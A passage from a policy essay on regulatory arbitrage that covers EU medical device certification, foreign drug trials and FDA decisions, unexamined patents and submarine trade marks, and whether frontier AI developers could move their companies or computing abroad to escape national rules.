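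The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses all these methods. Every notified body had to apply for a new authorisation, and experts from other countries and the Commission joined the national authority in assessing it. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. For the riskiest implants, an independent panel can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals. Notified bodies must also tell one another about these refusals and withdrawals. The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep collecting safety data after launch. Previously, manufacturers put almost all their effort into getting the CE mark, according to *Medical Device Development Process, and Associated Risks and Legislative Aspects*.

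The regulation became mandatory in May 2021, when only about 20 bodies had the new authorisation. Others had given up device work or were still waiting for authorisation, and British bodies had lost their role when the United Kingdom left the EU. Manufacturers had to get new certificates for thousands of devices already on sale. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals and manufacturers warned of shortages, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. The number of authorised bodies has since recovered to about 50.

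The bottleneck delayed the reform as well as the devices, because older products could stay on the market under certificates from the old system. Nobody knows yet how many injuries the stricter rules have prevented. Germany's regulator recorded only 184 device-related deaths between 2005 and 2015, according to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR)*, so a fall in deaths would be hard to detect. A government that planned to use private assessors for AI could avoid some of the delay by authorising enough of them before making their approval compulsory.

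### Running the trials abroad

American law regulates the testing and sale of drugs separately. To test an unapproved drug on people in the United States, a company must first file an Investigational New Drug application with the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial if it finds the risks unreasonable. The application exempts the company from a ban on shipping unapproved drugs between states, so a trial held entirely abroad does not need one. The trial permit is therefore an origin rule, which depends on where the drug is tested, while approval for sale is a destination rule, which depends on where it is sold.

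A company can run a trial abroad without the FDA's advance review and still submit the results to the agency. According to *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (Bollyky, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US Congress, the FDA changed its regulations in 2008 to accept data from such trials, provided that they followed international standards of good clinical practice and that the agency could inspect them.

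Foreign trial data were already common in applications to the FDA. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) examined the drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the 121 applications with enough information, 97 included data from foreign trials, and 10 of those relied on it entirely. Foreign sites had enrolled 78 per cent of the participants, although a single Swedish trial of almost 83,000 people inflated that figure. For drugs alone, the share was 57 per cent.

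Americans have since become a smaller minority. They made up 35 per cent of participants in trials of new drugs approved from 2015 to 2019, according to FDA, and 20 per cent in the cancer drug trials covered by FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025* (2026). Two of the 46 new drugs in that report were tested with essentially no American participants: a cream for hand eczema and a drug that prepares leukaemia patients for transplants. The decline has not been steady. The median American share rose from 33 per cent for drugs approved in 2017 to 47 per cent in 2020, then fell to 25 per cent in 2023, according to *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*.

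Most clinical trials run abroad are not arbitrage. In 2008 about 60 per cent of the foreign trial sites were in Western Europe, where the rules are not notably lax. Companies run trials abroad to find enough patients, save money and meet the requirements of other countries where they want to sell.

China is the most debated case. Bollyky told Congress that China's share of new clinical trials worldwide rose from 1 per cent in 2009 to about 30 per cent in 2024, after its regulator cut the time for approving a trial from years to weeks. Early trials there are three to five times faster than in the United States and cost a third to a half as much. Small companies can test a drug on people in China, learn whether it works, and later use the data in an American application. Bollyky lists the lighter approval process among several causes of the growth, including state funding and hospitals that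 can each enrol hundreds of patients.

*Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials* (Hwang, 2026), prepared for the same hearing, gives reason to doubt that trials are leaving America in large numbers. The number of early cancer trials stayed roughly stable in the United States and Europe while it grew in China. In Hwang's preliminary analysis of the cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2018 to 2025, the share of first-in-human trials with an American site fell from 98 to 88 per cent, while the share with at least one Chinese site rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Much of the growth in China appears to come from Chinese companies testing their own discoveries at home, which is not arbitrage.

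Even so, the FDA oversees foreign trials much less closely. For the 2008 approvals it inspected 1.9 per cent of American trial sites and 0.7 per cent of foreign ones. Bollyky cites a later count of 2,732 inspections between 2016 and mid-2023, of which 20 were in China and 93 per cent in the United States. The agency often learns of a foreign trial only when the company submits the results. It can then reject the data, but it is too late to protect the people who took the drug in the trial. A rule on releasing AI models similarly comes too late for dangers that arise in training.

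### The refusal of sintilimab

The FDA showed in 2022 that it could still block this route to approval. The Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly wanted to sell sintilimab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours, for a common type of lung cancer. The main evidence was ORIENT-11, a trial of 397 patients conducted entirely in China. Patients who received sintilimab with chemotherapy went a median of 8.9 months before their cancer progressed or they died, compared with 5.0 months for those who received chemotherapy and a placebo.

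The FDA may approve a drug on foreign data alone if the data apply to American patients and medical practice, the investigators have recognised competence, and the agency can validate the results by inspection or other means. Singh (2022), in *FDA Opening Remarks*, argued to the agency's advisers that ORIENT-11, a trial of sintilimab, fell short. American doctors had largely stopped giving chemotherapy alone to patients like those in the trial, because in August 2018 the FDA had approved a combination with pembrolizumab, a similar antibody, that helped them live longer. ORIENT-11 started enrolling after that approval but compared sintilimab with a treatment American doctors considered substandard. It was not designed to test whether patients lived longer, and its participants were younger and more often male than American patients. The researchers had not updated the consent forms when the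 standard treatment changed.

The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 for requiring more evidence on sintilimab, as The Cancer Letter's *In a 14:1 vote, ODAC nixes a PD-1 drug developed in China* (2022) reported. In March 2022 the FDA declined to approve the drug and recommended a trial in several regions comparing it with standard care, according to Healio's *FDA rejects sintilimab with chemotherapy for non-small cell lung cancer* (2022).

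The companies had a reasonable complaint. Innovent said it had relied on remarks that Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, made in 2019. Citeline's *Casualty Of Change?* reports Pazdur's reply that changes in treatment and in society had altered the agency's thinking. Lilly's representative said the trial the FDA wanted would have needed more than 2,000 patients and about seven years, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC votes no to approval of frontline sintilimab chemotherapy*. China had not yet approved the pembrolizumab combination when ORIENT-11 began, so chemotherapy alone was a defensible comparison there. A competitor might also have lowered prices, though the FDA does not consider price in its decisions.

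The refusal was still justified by the FDA's own test, because the trial could not show whether American patients would do better on sintilimab than on their existing treatment. Innovent had consulted only Chinese regulators about the trial, and Singh said the FDA would probably have advised a different comparison. The decision also had consequences for other drugs, because at least 25 other cancer drug programmes were running their trials only in China.

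The FDA has been more flexible where American patients have few alternatives. In April 2025 it approved penpulimab for a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States and much more common in southern China. Only 1 per cent of the 421 trial participants were American. One of the trials took place entirely in China, and FDA inspectors visited three of its investigators, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026).

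Some members of Congress want a stricter rule. In April 2026 a House committee approved a report that would bar the FDA from considering data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea when companies apply to start American trials, according to Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* (2026). According to BioCentury's *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026), the language is not binding and is unlikely to survive. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reported that, after three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, lawmakers also asked the FDA to reject data from any Chinese site it had not recently audited.

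In September 2026 the FDA chose closer inspection over a ban. It promised more visits to foreign sites, including those running Phase 1 trials, and more publicity when a government blocks access. It has also proposed halving the application fee for drugs with at least one Phase 1 trial based in the United States, which would make arbitrage less attractive by lowering the cost of staying.

Hwang argues against excluding data by country. Among cancer drugs approved in the United States, the EU or Japan since 2019, 37 per cent of those from China offered substantial benefit on a standard European scale, against 16 per cent of the rest. A blanket ban would therefore deprive American patients of some unusually good medicines, although the figures do not show that Chinese research is better in general, since companies probably send only their best Chinese drugs abroad. It would also exclude careful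 trials along with careless ones, whereas a rule about the choice of comparison treatment would apply to any trial with the fault in ORIENT-11, whatever its country.

### Drug lag and trust in foreign regulators

Strict approval also causes deaths by making patients wait for drugs. The phrase "drug lag" dates from the years after 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked as well as that they were safe. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative the FDA had not approved, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs from about 40 a year to about 16. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that some of the missing drugs were useless.

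William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain over the following decade and found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in America. He later argued that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s, though other drugs of the same type were safer and did save lives.

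The American lag later disappeared even though Congress kept the requirement for proof. A 1992 law set deadlines for the FDA's decisions and let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In 2025, 70 per cent of the new drugs it approved had not yet been approved anywhere else, according to Hwang. Much of the delay that Wardell measured probably came from slow review more than from high standards, and a government can speed up review by hiring more reviewers.

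Duplicate testing causes another kind of delay. In 1998, drug regulators agreed on guidance that encouraged companies to run a trial in one region and then a smaller "bridging" study in the next. Singh acknowledged in a presentation that this sequence had delayed access to important drugs. Since 2017 the regulators have preferred a single trial across several regions, which gives each of them evidence about its own patients at the same time.

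Companies may also decide not to apply in small countries, where the market can be worth less than the cost of applying. Many of these countries therefore practise reliance, which means using a trusted foreign regulator's assessment while keeping the final decision. Britain introduced such a scheme in January 2024, after leaving the European system. A company that already has approval from the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland or Singapore can ask the British regulator to rely on it. The regulator aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 in others. In Project Orbis, which the FDA leads, several countries review the same cancer drug at the same time and each makes its own decision.

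Reliance works less well when good regulators disagree. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, on evidence that the drug cleared protein deposits from the brain. Six months later the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusing it, because the trials did not clearly show that patients benefited. A country that automatically accepted every American approval would have had to accept aducanumab.

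Whether reliance is worth this risk depends on how much harm a bad product can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country receives 20 new drugs. One would kill 5,000 people before doctors noticed, and each of the others would save 500 lives a year. A full review takes a year and catches the bad drug, which saves 5,000 lives, but 9,500 people die because the good drugs are delayed. A 60-day reliance review causes only about 1,600 such deaths. Even if the foreign regulator misses one bad drug in five, reliance saves an expected 4,000 lives by blocking the bad drug, for a net gain of 2,400 lives, compared with a net loss of 4,500 under full review. If the bad drug would kill 50,000, the full review is slightly better, saving a net 40,500 lives against 38,400. A country that fears rare but very large disasters therefore has more reason to examine products itself.

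Reliance also leaves companies less room for arbitrage than the old European device system did. A company applying in Britain can choose which of its foreign approvals to present, but the British government decides which regulators are on the list and can refuse a drug even if one of them has approved it. Under the old device system, a London hospital in 2012 had no comparable protection against a hip implant certified in Slovakia.

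## Registering without examining: patents and trade marks

Britain's medicines regulator can rely on an American approval because American reviewers have already studied the drug. A patent may not give the same assurance, because some patent offices never check whether an invention is new.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years and only in the countries where the patent is in force. The invention must be new, not obvious to a skilled person, and usable in industry. In an examining office, a specialist searches earlier patents and publications, sends the applicant any objections, and refuses the application if the applicant cannot overcome them. A registering office checks that the applicant has described the invention, filled in the forms and paid the fee, and then grants the patent. If the invention turns out not to be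 new, a competitor usually has to go to court to have the patent revoked.

The United States and the European Patent Office, which serves 39 countries, examine patent applications, while South Africa registers them without examination. Germany and Austria examine patents but also register "utility models", a shorter-lived right, without checking whether the invention is new.

A drug company chooses a regulator to get permission to sell a drug that it could not otherwise sell. An inventor does not need a patent to sell a product, and chooses a patent office to gain a right whose value depends on how courts and competitors treat it.

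### Why the Netherlands stopped examining

The Dutch patent office examined applications until 1995. By then many inventors preferred the European Patent Office, which examines an invention once for many countries, and Dutch national applications had fallen to about 750 in 1992, according to Mondaq's *New Dutch Patent Regime Successful*. The government expected too few cases to maintain its examiners' expertise. It also thought small firms wanted something cheaper and quicker than a European patent, according to Internetconsultatie.nl's *Wijziging van de Rijksoctrooiwet 1995* (2024), the official explanation of a later patent bill. A small country that wanted to examine frontier AI models would face a similar problem, since only a handful of companies build them.

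From April 1995 applicants in the Netherlands could choose between two unexamined patents. The Dutch patent office registered a six-year patent automatically, 18 months after filing. For a 20-year patent it also searched for earlier inventions and sent the applicant the results, but it granted the patent whatever it found. In 2005 it granted 602 six-year patents and 1,771 20-year ones, according to Patent Librarian's *Dutch Six-Year Patent Will End in 2008* (2007). The government abolished the six-year patent because users felt it gave them too little legal security, as Daily Dose of IP (2007) reported. The change took effect on 5 June 2008, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Evaluation Act 2006 of National Patent Act 1995* (2008). After that every applicant had to request a search, but the office still could not refuse a patent because the invention was not new.

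The government had foreseen that foreigners might exploit such a system. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an inventor can file one international application and decide about 30 months later in which of 158 countries to seek a patent. When the Netherlands stopped examining applications, it also stopped turning these international applications directly into Dutch patents. Applicants had to go through the European Patent Office, which would refuse the worst applications.

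Foreigners could still apply to the Dutch office directly, and from mid-2021 many did. The Netherlands Patent Office (2023) described a flood of copies, often machine translations, of applications that China's patent office had already published, in many cases years earlier. The inventions were therefore no longer new, so the Dutch patents were void from the start. In early 2022 the copies made up half of all Dutch applications, and many applicants asked for faster processing.

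Octrooicentrum Nederland (2023), the Dutch patent office, concluded that most applicants who filed copies were probably after subsidies that local governments in China paid for foreign patent certificates. Dutch patent law gave the office no power to refuse even an obvious copy. On the advice of the government's lawyers, it turned to a general rule of civil law against abusing a legal power. From 1 September 2022 it stopped processing copies unless the applicant could show a legitimate purpose, and such applications almost ceased. Managing IP's *Data* reports that Chinese firms' applications to the major patent offices also fell after the Chinese government cancelled subsidies.

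The Netherlands now plans to return to examining every application, and to let anyone object to a patent within nine months of its grant. According to Octrooicentrum Nederland (2026), the bill had reached the Council of State, which advises on legislation, by April 2026. Training an examiner takes three years, so the patent office has already begun hiring.

France made a similar change sooner. Its patent office could previously refuse a patent for lack of novelty only when the lack was obvious. For applications filed since 22 May 2020, the office fully examines whether the invention is new and inventive, and competitors can now oppose a patent there without going to court. France acted largely because small firms found unexamined patents too uncertain to rely on. Switzerland's parliament has approved a reform in the same direction.

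### The patent that named an AI system as inventor

In 2018 the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler began applying for patents on a fractal-shaped food container and a flashing emergency light. He said that an AI system called DABUS had invented both without human help. The applications named DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, led the legal team.

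By July 2021 the British, European and American patent offices had all refused Thaler's applications naming the AI system DABUS as inventor, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *South Africa allows patent to AI inventor* (2021). Their main ground was that only a natural person can be an inventor. According to IIPLA's *South Africa Grants First Patent Naming AI Inventor DABUS*, they also reasoned that an inventor needs legal personality to exercise patent rights, and that a machine has none. That reasoning affected Thaler's claim to ownership as well, because a machine that cannot own an invention cannot transfer one to him.

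On 28 July 2021 South Africa granted patent 2021/03242 for the food container. According to Mondaq's *South African Patent Office's recent grant of a patent* (2021), the inventor entry reads "DABUS, The invention was autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* says the grant was possible because South African law does not define "inventor" and the office does not examine the substance of an application.

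The offices that refused Thaler's applications did so at an early formal stage, before considering whether the container was new. An applicant must name an inventor, and in their view he had not named one. Many critics concluded that an examining office would have caught the problem, but IT-Online argues that substantive examination is beside the point, since South Africa's office seems not to have carried out even its formal check properly. The Conversation's *In a world first, South Africa grants a patent* suggests the grant may have been no mistake, because government policy since 2018 had favoured patent reform. Either explanation is possible, so the grant is better evidence of how little a registering office may look at than of any South African decision that machines can invent.

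The patent has no legal force outside South Africa. The Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty on patents and trade marks that nearly every country has joined, makes patents for the same invention in different countries independent of one another. Thaler cannot use the South African patent to stop a German firm from selling fractal containers in Germany, and no other patent office has to follow the decision. IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination* (2021) noted that the grant might mean less than one elsewhere, though Thaler's team celebrated it. Even inside South Africa, anyone may ask a court to revoke the patent.

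JURIST's *South Africa approves world's first patent with AI inventor* (2021) reported that two days after the grant, an Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, held that a machine could be an inventor under Australia's patent law, which does not define "inventor" either. A larger panel of the same court overturned that ruling in April 2022. The European Patent Office's appeal board ruled against Thaler in December 2021, a US federal appeals court in August 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in December 2023. Each body interpreted its own law. Thaler gained only publicity abroad, which may have been much of what his team wanted, since they had filed in strict countries as well as lenient ones.

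### The filing date travels

Countries do accept application dates from each other's patent offices. Under the Paris Convention, an inventor who files in one member country has 12 months to file in others and claim the date of the first filing, called the priority date. The Dutch patent act, which WIPO publishes, contains this rule, as other members' laws do.

Suppose an inventor applies for a patent in South Africa on 1 March 2027, a rival publishes the same idea in June, and the inventor applies to the European Patent Office the following February. The European examiner ignores the rival's article because the European application is treated as if the inventor had filed it on 1 March 2027. But the examiner still searches everything published before that date and may refuse the patent. The inventor keeps the date even if the South African application later fails. The Chinese copies could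 not benefit from this rule because their owners had missed the 12-month deadline, often by years.

Accepting a foreign filing date requires little trust, because the foreign office only has to record correctly what it received and when. A careless office therefore does not weaken other countries' standards. A firm can still gain from choosing where to file first if some countries keep their applications harder to find.

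### Submarine trade marks

A trade mark is a name or sign that identifies a company's products. Under the Paris Convention, a company that applies for a trade mark in one country has six months to apply in others and keep its original filing date. The US Patent and Trademark Office puts new applications online within days, and journalists and competitors search them for clues to future products. A company with a secret product therefore has a reason to delay its American application, but someone else may register the name first.

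Apple found a way to avoid both risks. It applied for "Apple Watch" in Trinidad and Tobago, which had no searchable online register, on 11 March 2014. On 9 September, the day it launched the watch, it applied in the United States and claimed the March date. It had done much the same with the iPhone. Fink, Fosfuri and colleagues (2017) showed in a conference presentation that a company called Ocean Telecom Services applied for the iPhone name in Trinidad and Tobago in March 2006 and in the United States in September, more than three months before Apple announced the phone.

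Fink, Fosfuri and colleagues (2018), in *Submarine Trademarks*, measured how common the practice is. From American applications filed since 2002, they selected those that claimed an earlier filing date based on an application in a country where new applications were hard to find. They removed applications by local companies and those that cited several countries. Most of the rest relied on filings in eight places: Honduras, Jamaica, Liechtenstein, Mauritius, Saint Lucia, Swaziland, Tonga, and Trinidad and Tobago. The researchers then used records of later transfers to match shell companies to brands.

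They found 1,136 such applications between 2006 and 2016, less than 0.03 per cent of all American filings, although the annual number rose about fourfold. Apple filed 412 from 2002 to 2016, more than half of its trade mark applications, and used 17 shell companies for some of them. Google filed 92. Amazon filed 40, including 34 in the names of shell companies.

To test whether the secrecy worked, Fink and colleagues compared how often Americans searched Google for the names in the 180 days before and after each product's announcement, on an index from 0 to 100. Before the announcement, searches averaged 0.6 for submarine trade marks and 3.3 for ordinary ones from the same group of companies. Afterwards, both averaged about 23. Fink and colleagues caution that companies that use submarine trade marks may also guard their secrets better in other ways. Most of the ordinary applications reached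 the American register on or near the announcement date, so the register can explain few of the earlier searches for those names.

Their model of the choice helps explain why the practice is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product would earn $100 million if no rival copied it early. If the company waits until launch, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone else holds the name and takes half the profit in exchange.

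| Choice | What can go wrong | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Apply at home early | One rival sees the application and launches a copy at the same time | $44 million |
| Wait until launch | Someone else may have the name | $97.5 million |
| Apply abroad early, at home on launch | Little, but lawyers and a shell company cost $50,000 | $99.95 million |

The early application at home is the worst option because, in the model, two equal competitors each earn four-ninths of what a single seller would. The foreign application is better than waiting by about $2.45 million. For a product worth $1 million, waiting is better, because it costs $25,000 on average and the foreign application costs $50,000. With these numbers, the foreign application pays only for products worth more than $2 million.

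The practice is lawful jurisdictional arbitrage on a small scale. The company chooses a country with a less accessible register and avoids up to six months of publicity, but the American office still examines the trade mark. American law has a version of the "genuine link" test from shipping, under which an American company cannot rely on a foreign registration unless it has a real business in that country. The test does not stop the practice, because the company can still claim the foreign filing date and then register on a different ground, that it intends to use the trade mark in the United States.

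### What unexamined rights cost

The legal scholar Mark Lemley made the best-known case against careful examination in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001). He argued that only about 2 per cent of American patents ever led to a lawsuit, so it was cheaper for courts to examine those few closely than for officials to examine them all that way. Dutch figures give his argument some support, since fewer than half of Dutch patents are still in force five years after the application and only 6 per cent last the full 20 years. Registration is also quick, and one response to the Dutch consultation on Internetconsultatie.nl asked the government to keep some kind of unexamined right for that reason. Even without examination, the public gets a published description of the invention.

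The burden falls on competitors. A small firm that receives a threatening letter about a Dutch patent cannot tell from the grant whether the patent is valid. The firm must hire a lawyer and sue in a civil court to have it cancelled. Some firms will abandon a product instead, and nobody records how often this happens.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman measured part of this effect in the United States. The court that hears patent appeals assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges cancel patents more readily than others, so chance partly decides which patents survive. In a 2015 article they estimated that cancelling a patent raised later inventors' citations of it by about 50 per cent on average. The effect came mainly from large companies' patents that had held back small firms, in fields such as computing and medical instruments. American examiners had approved all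 of these patents, so the study shows how much a doubtful patent can hinder later inventors, but not how many more doubtful patents result from registration without examination.

Examiners make mistakes too. Joachim Henkel and Hans Zischka found that German courts wholly or partly cancelled most of the examiner-approved patents they ruled on between 2010 and 2012. Companies mainly challenge patents that look weak, so the figure overstates the general error rate, but the finding still makes it harder to blame bad patents solely on registration without examination.

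The Dutch case for examination rests largely on what businesses told the government. Small firms, which the 1995 reform was meant to help, said they wanted a reliable patent even if it cost more. A critic on Internetconsultatie.nl replied that the evaluation behind the bill had never recommended examination, and suspected that the real reason was the rise in poor foreign applications since 2019. If so, the office had already dealt with the worst of these applications by refusing copies. The government also mentions applications that slightly change an old invention, which are harder to refuse in that way.

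As a compromise, Australia registered "innovation patents" without examination but required an owner to have one examined before suing anybody. This saved the cost of examining patents that nobody enforced. Competitors still had to guess which ones would survive examination, and Australia stopped accepting new applications in August 2021.

Lemley's argument is weaker for AI models than for patents. A company that loses sales to a bad patent has the money and motive to challenge it, and a court can cancel the patent. The victims of an unsafe model may be scattered and may not know which model harmed them, and a court cannot undo an injury or recall published weights.

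### What makes a foreign listing worth having

Firms gain from shopping for a registry or an approver when someone elsewhere accepts the result. Apple's application in Trinidad and Tobago was useful in the United States because American law accepts the filing date. Thaler's South African patent was not useful abroad, because no other country accepts the patent itself. Companies have much more to gain from choosing an assessor under mutual recognition of medicines, because other countries accept the assessor's judgement.

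The party that accepts the listing need not be a regulator. The Dutch copies were worthless as patents but apparently worth money to applicants because local officials in China treated a foreign certificate as a sign of innovation.

Suppose a country offered to register any frontier model whose developer filled in a form. The entry would not satisfy the EU's AI Office or replace China's model filing, in which officials test the service, so it would save no work for a developer that wanted customers in those markets. The register would attract developers if another government accepted its entries in place of a review, or if a ministry buying software took an entry as proof that someone had checked the model. If governments agreed to accept one another's registrations, a confidential register would also attract developers who wanted to keep their plans from competitors.

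The new Dutch bill contains a safeguard against this. It would let international applications lead directly to Dutch patents again, but only because the office would then examine all of them. Governments could apply the same condition to AI by accepting a foreign registration only if officials had tested the model and had the power to refuse it.

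## Moving an AI company or its computing abroad

A developer that disliked its country's rules could do more than file a form elsewhere. It could move the whole company, or only the computing that trains its models. Opponents of strict licensing often argue that developers would do this, and their argument has five premises:

1. Another country has lighter rules.
2. That country would accept the developer.
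3. The developer can take what it needs, mainly chips, staff, money and models.
4. The old regulator loses its hold on the developer once it has gone.
5. The developer saves more than the move costs.

A destination rule applies to models sold or used in a country, even if the developer has moved abroad, so the argument about relocation matters mainly for rules on training. No country yet requires a licence to train a model, so the first to introduce one would be stricter than all the others, and the developer would have many countries with lighter rules to choose from.

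### Offers to host Anthropic

Several European politicians tried to attract Anthropic in 2026, during its disputes with the American government. Those disputes gave the company stronger reasons to leave the United States than any licensing law has yet given an AI developer to move.

The first dispute was over military contracts. In late February the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic drop clauses forbidding the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label no American firm had received before, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, saying the blacklisting could cost it billions of dollars.

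DW's *AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?* (2026) reports that Matthias Mieves, a German politician, asked the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission to offer Anthropic a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, along with European investors and a guaranteed partnership. Mieves admitted that the plan would probably fail. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, pointed out that Amazon and Google were among Anthropic's main investors and that moving abroad might endanger its contracts and cash.

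British officials sketched more modest proposals, ranging from a bigger London office to a second stock market listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. PYMNTS reported that one insider thought the listing was unlikely. In April, Anthropic announced a new London office with room for up to 800 people, when it had just over 200 staff in the city (CDO Magazine, *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees*, 2026). The office was probably not a response to the officials' proposals, because they had planned to present them to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May.

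The second dispute was over the order of 12 June that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. A Commission spokesman told Euronews (2026) that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". On 28 June the Austrian government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, to the EU's technology commissioner. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that Pröll wanted the EU to explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" within its borders, and promised legal certainty, market access and capital. He did not explain how this would work, and UC Today's *Anthropic in the EU?* notes that the letter could have meant a subsidiary, a licensing arrangement or something deeper.

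Two days later the US Commerce Department lifted the last of the controls, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The letter can hardly have caused this, since the department had begun letting users back on 26 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing for government research. The company therefore ended the dispute more closely tied to Washington than before. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the Austrian idea unrealistic and said the Commission was unlikely to act on it. No formal offer has become public.

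This was an imperfect test of the relocation argument. The order lasted 18 days, far less time than a move would take, and the offer came from Austria, where the AI Act applies and regulation is hardly lighter. More money was at stake in the military dispute, and there too the company went to court and stayed.

Finding a willing host country seems easier than leaving the United States. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht argued in March 2026 that a public offer gives Anthropic no leverage, because the administration knows the company cannot leave. He added that such an offer would force Anthropic to refuse loudly to avoid retaliation. He recommends that allied democracies instead persuade American developers to place a sizeable minority of their computing and business abroad. The inducements he suggests include exemptions from copyright and data protection law and tax rates that compete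 with America's. Governments that took this advice would be loosening rules to win business, as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts.

### What a developer would have to take with it

A frontier developer needs an enormous number of chips, and few countries have that many. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, as Nolan reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Control is not the same as location, since an American company may own chips in Malaysia. *Chart of the Week* (2026), from the Austrian Economic Chamber (WKO), gives the capacity of data centres of every kind by location in June 2025: 53.7 gigawatts in the United States, 31.9 in China and 11.9 in the EU. It forecasts that the United States will invest about five times as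 much as Europe in new data centres up to 2030.

Leicht compares Anthropic, which was due to get about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a 2.2-gigawatt campus, with the EU, whose public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI chips in total. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt site in France, had only a preliminary agreement, and the EU's planned "gigafactories" would not open before 2028. A developer that moved to Europe would fall years behind its rivals while it waited for these sites to open.

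Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public also ties it to the United States. The company announced on 1 June that it had filed a confidential draft with the American securities regulator (Anthropic, 2026). Leicht thinks that moving would mean starting again with investors on a smaller stock exchange, probably after OpenAI had already listed.

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* makes the opposite case. It argues that as AI systems do more of the work, firms will depend less on where people want to live, because "a greater fraction of 'labour' can hop between datacentres". Companies will then choose countries for their computing capacity, cheap electricity and friendly regulation. This may well be right about staff, but a developer whose research depends on AI agents needs even more chips, so its choice of country would depend more on where it can get them. The argument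 is stronger for an ordinary software firm, which could rent the computing it needs almost anywhere.

### Exit controls

A developer that could afford to leave the US might still not be allowed to. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block such a move under two existing laws, without a new vote in Congress.

US export controls cover advanced AI chips, and carrying them out of the country counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A move would involve foreign banks, landlords or buyers, so the president could block the payments and perhaps the transfer of model weights.

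A developer could not easily move abroad in secret. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier company would have to move millions. If it left its chips behind, it would need new ones, and chipmakers around the world depend on American software and equipment that Washington can withhold. Banks that want to do business in the United States would also have to stop serving it. Redwood Research concludes that threatening to relocate is useless in bargaining, except perhaps for a developer so far ahead of its rivals that it could absorb all these losses.

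The analysis acknowledges that it found no good estimates of where each company's computing is. It infers from the location of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's data centres that most is in the United States. It also acknowledges that it relies on a broad reading of the emergency law, which the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research replies that tariffs are taxes, while the law was written to allow bans on transactions.

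That seems correct for money and chips, but it is less clear for model weights. The emergency law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a file of weights as informational material. The government would have a stronger legal case if it put the weights under export controls first, as it did in June 2026.

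The prediction also depends on the government wanting to stop the move, as one that had just passed a strict licensing law presumably would. But the powers are federal, and they do not stop a developer from leaving California for Texas.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not giving foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). So a Chinese developer could keep selling foreigners access to a restricted model from home but would need permission to put the model in a data centre in Singapore. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely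 exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

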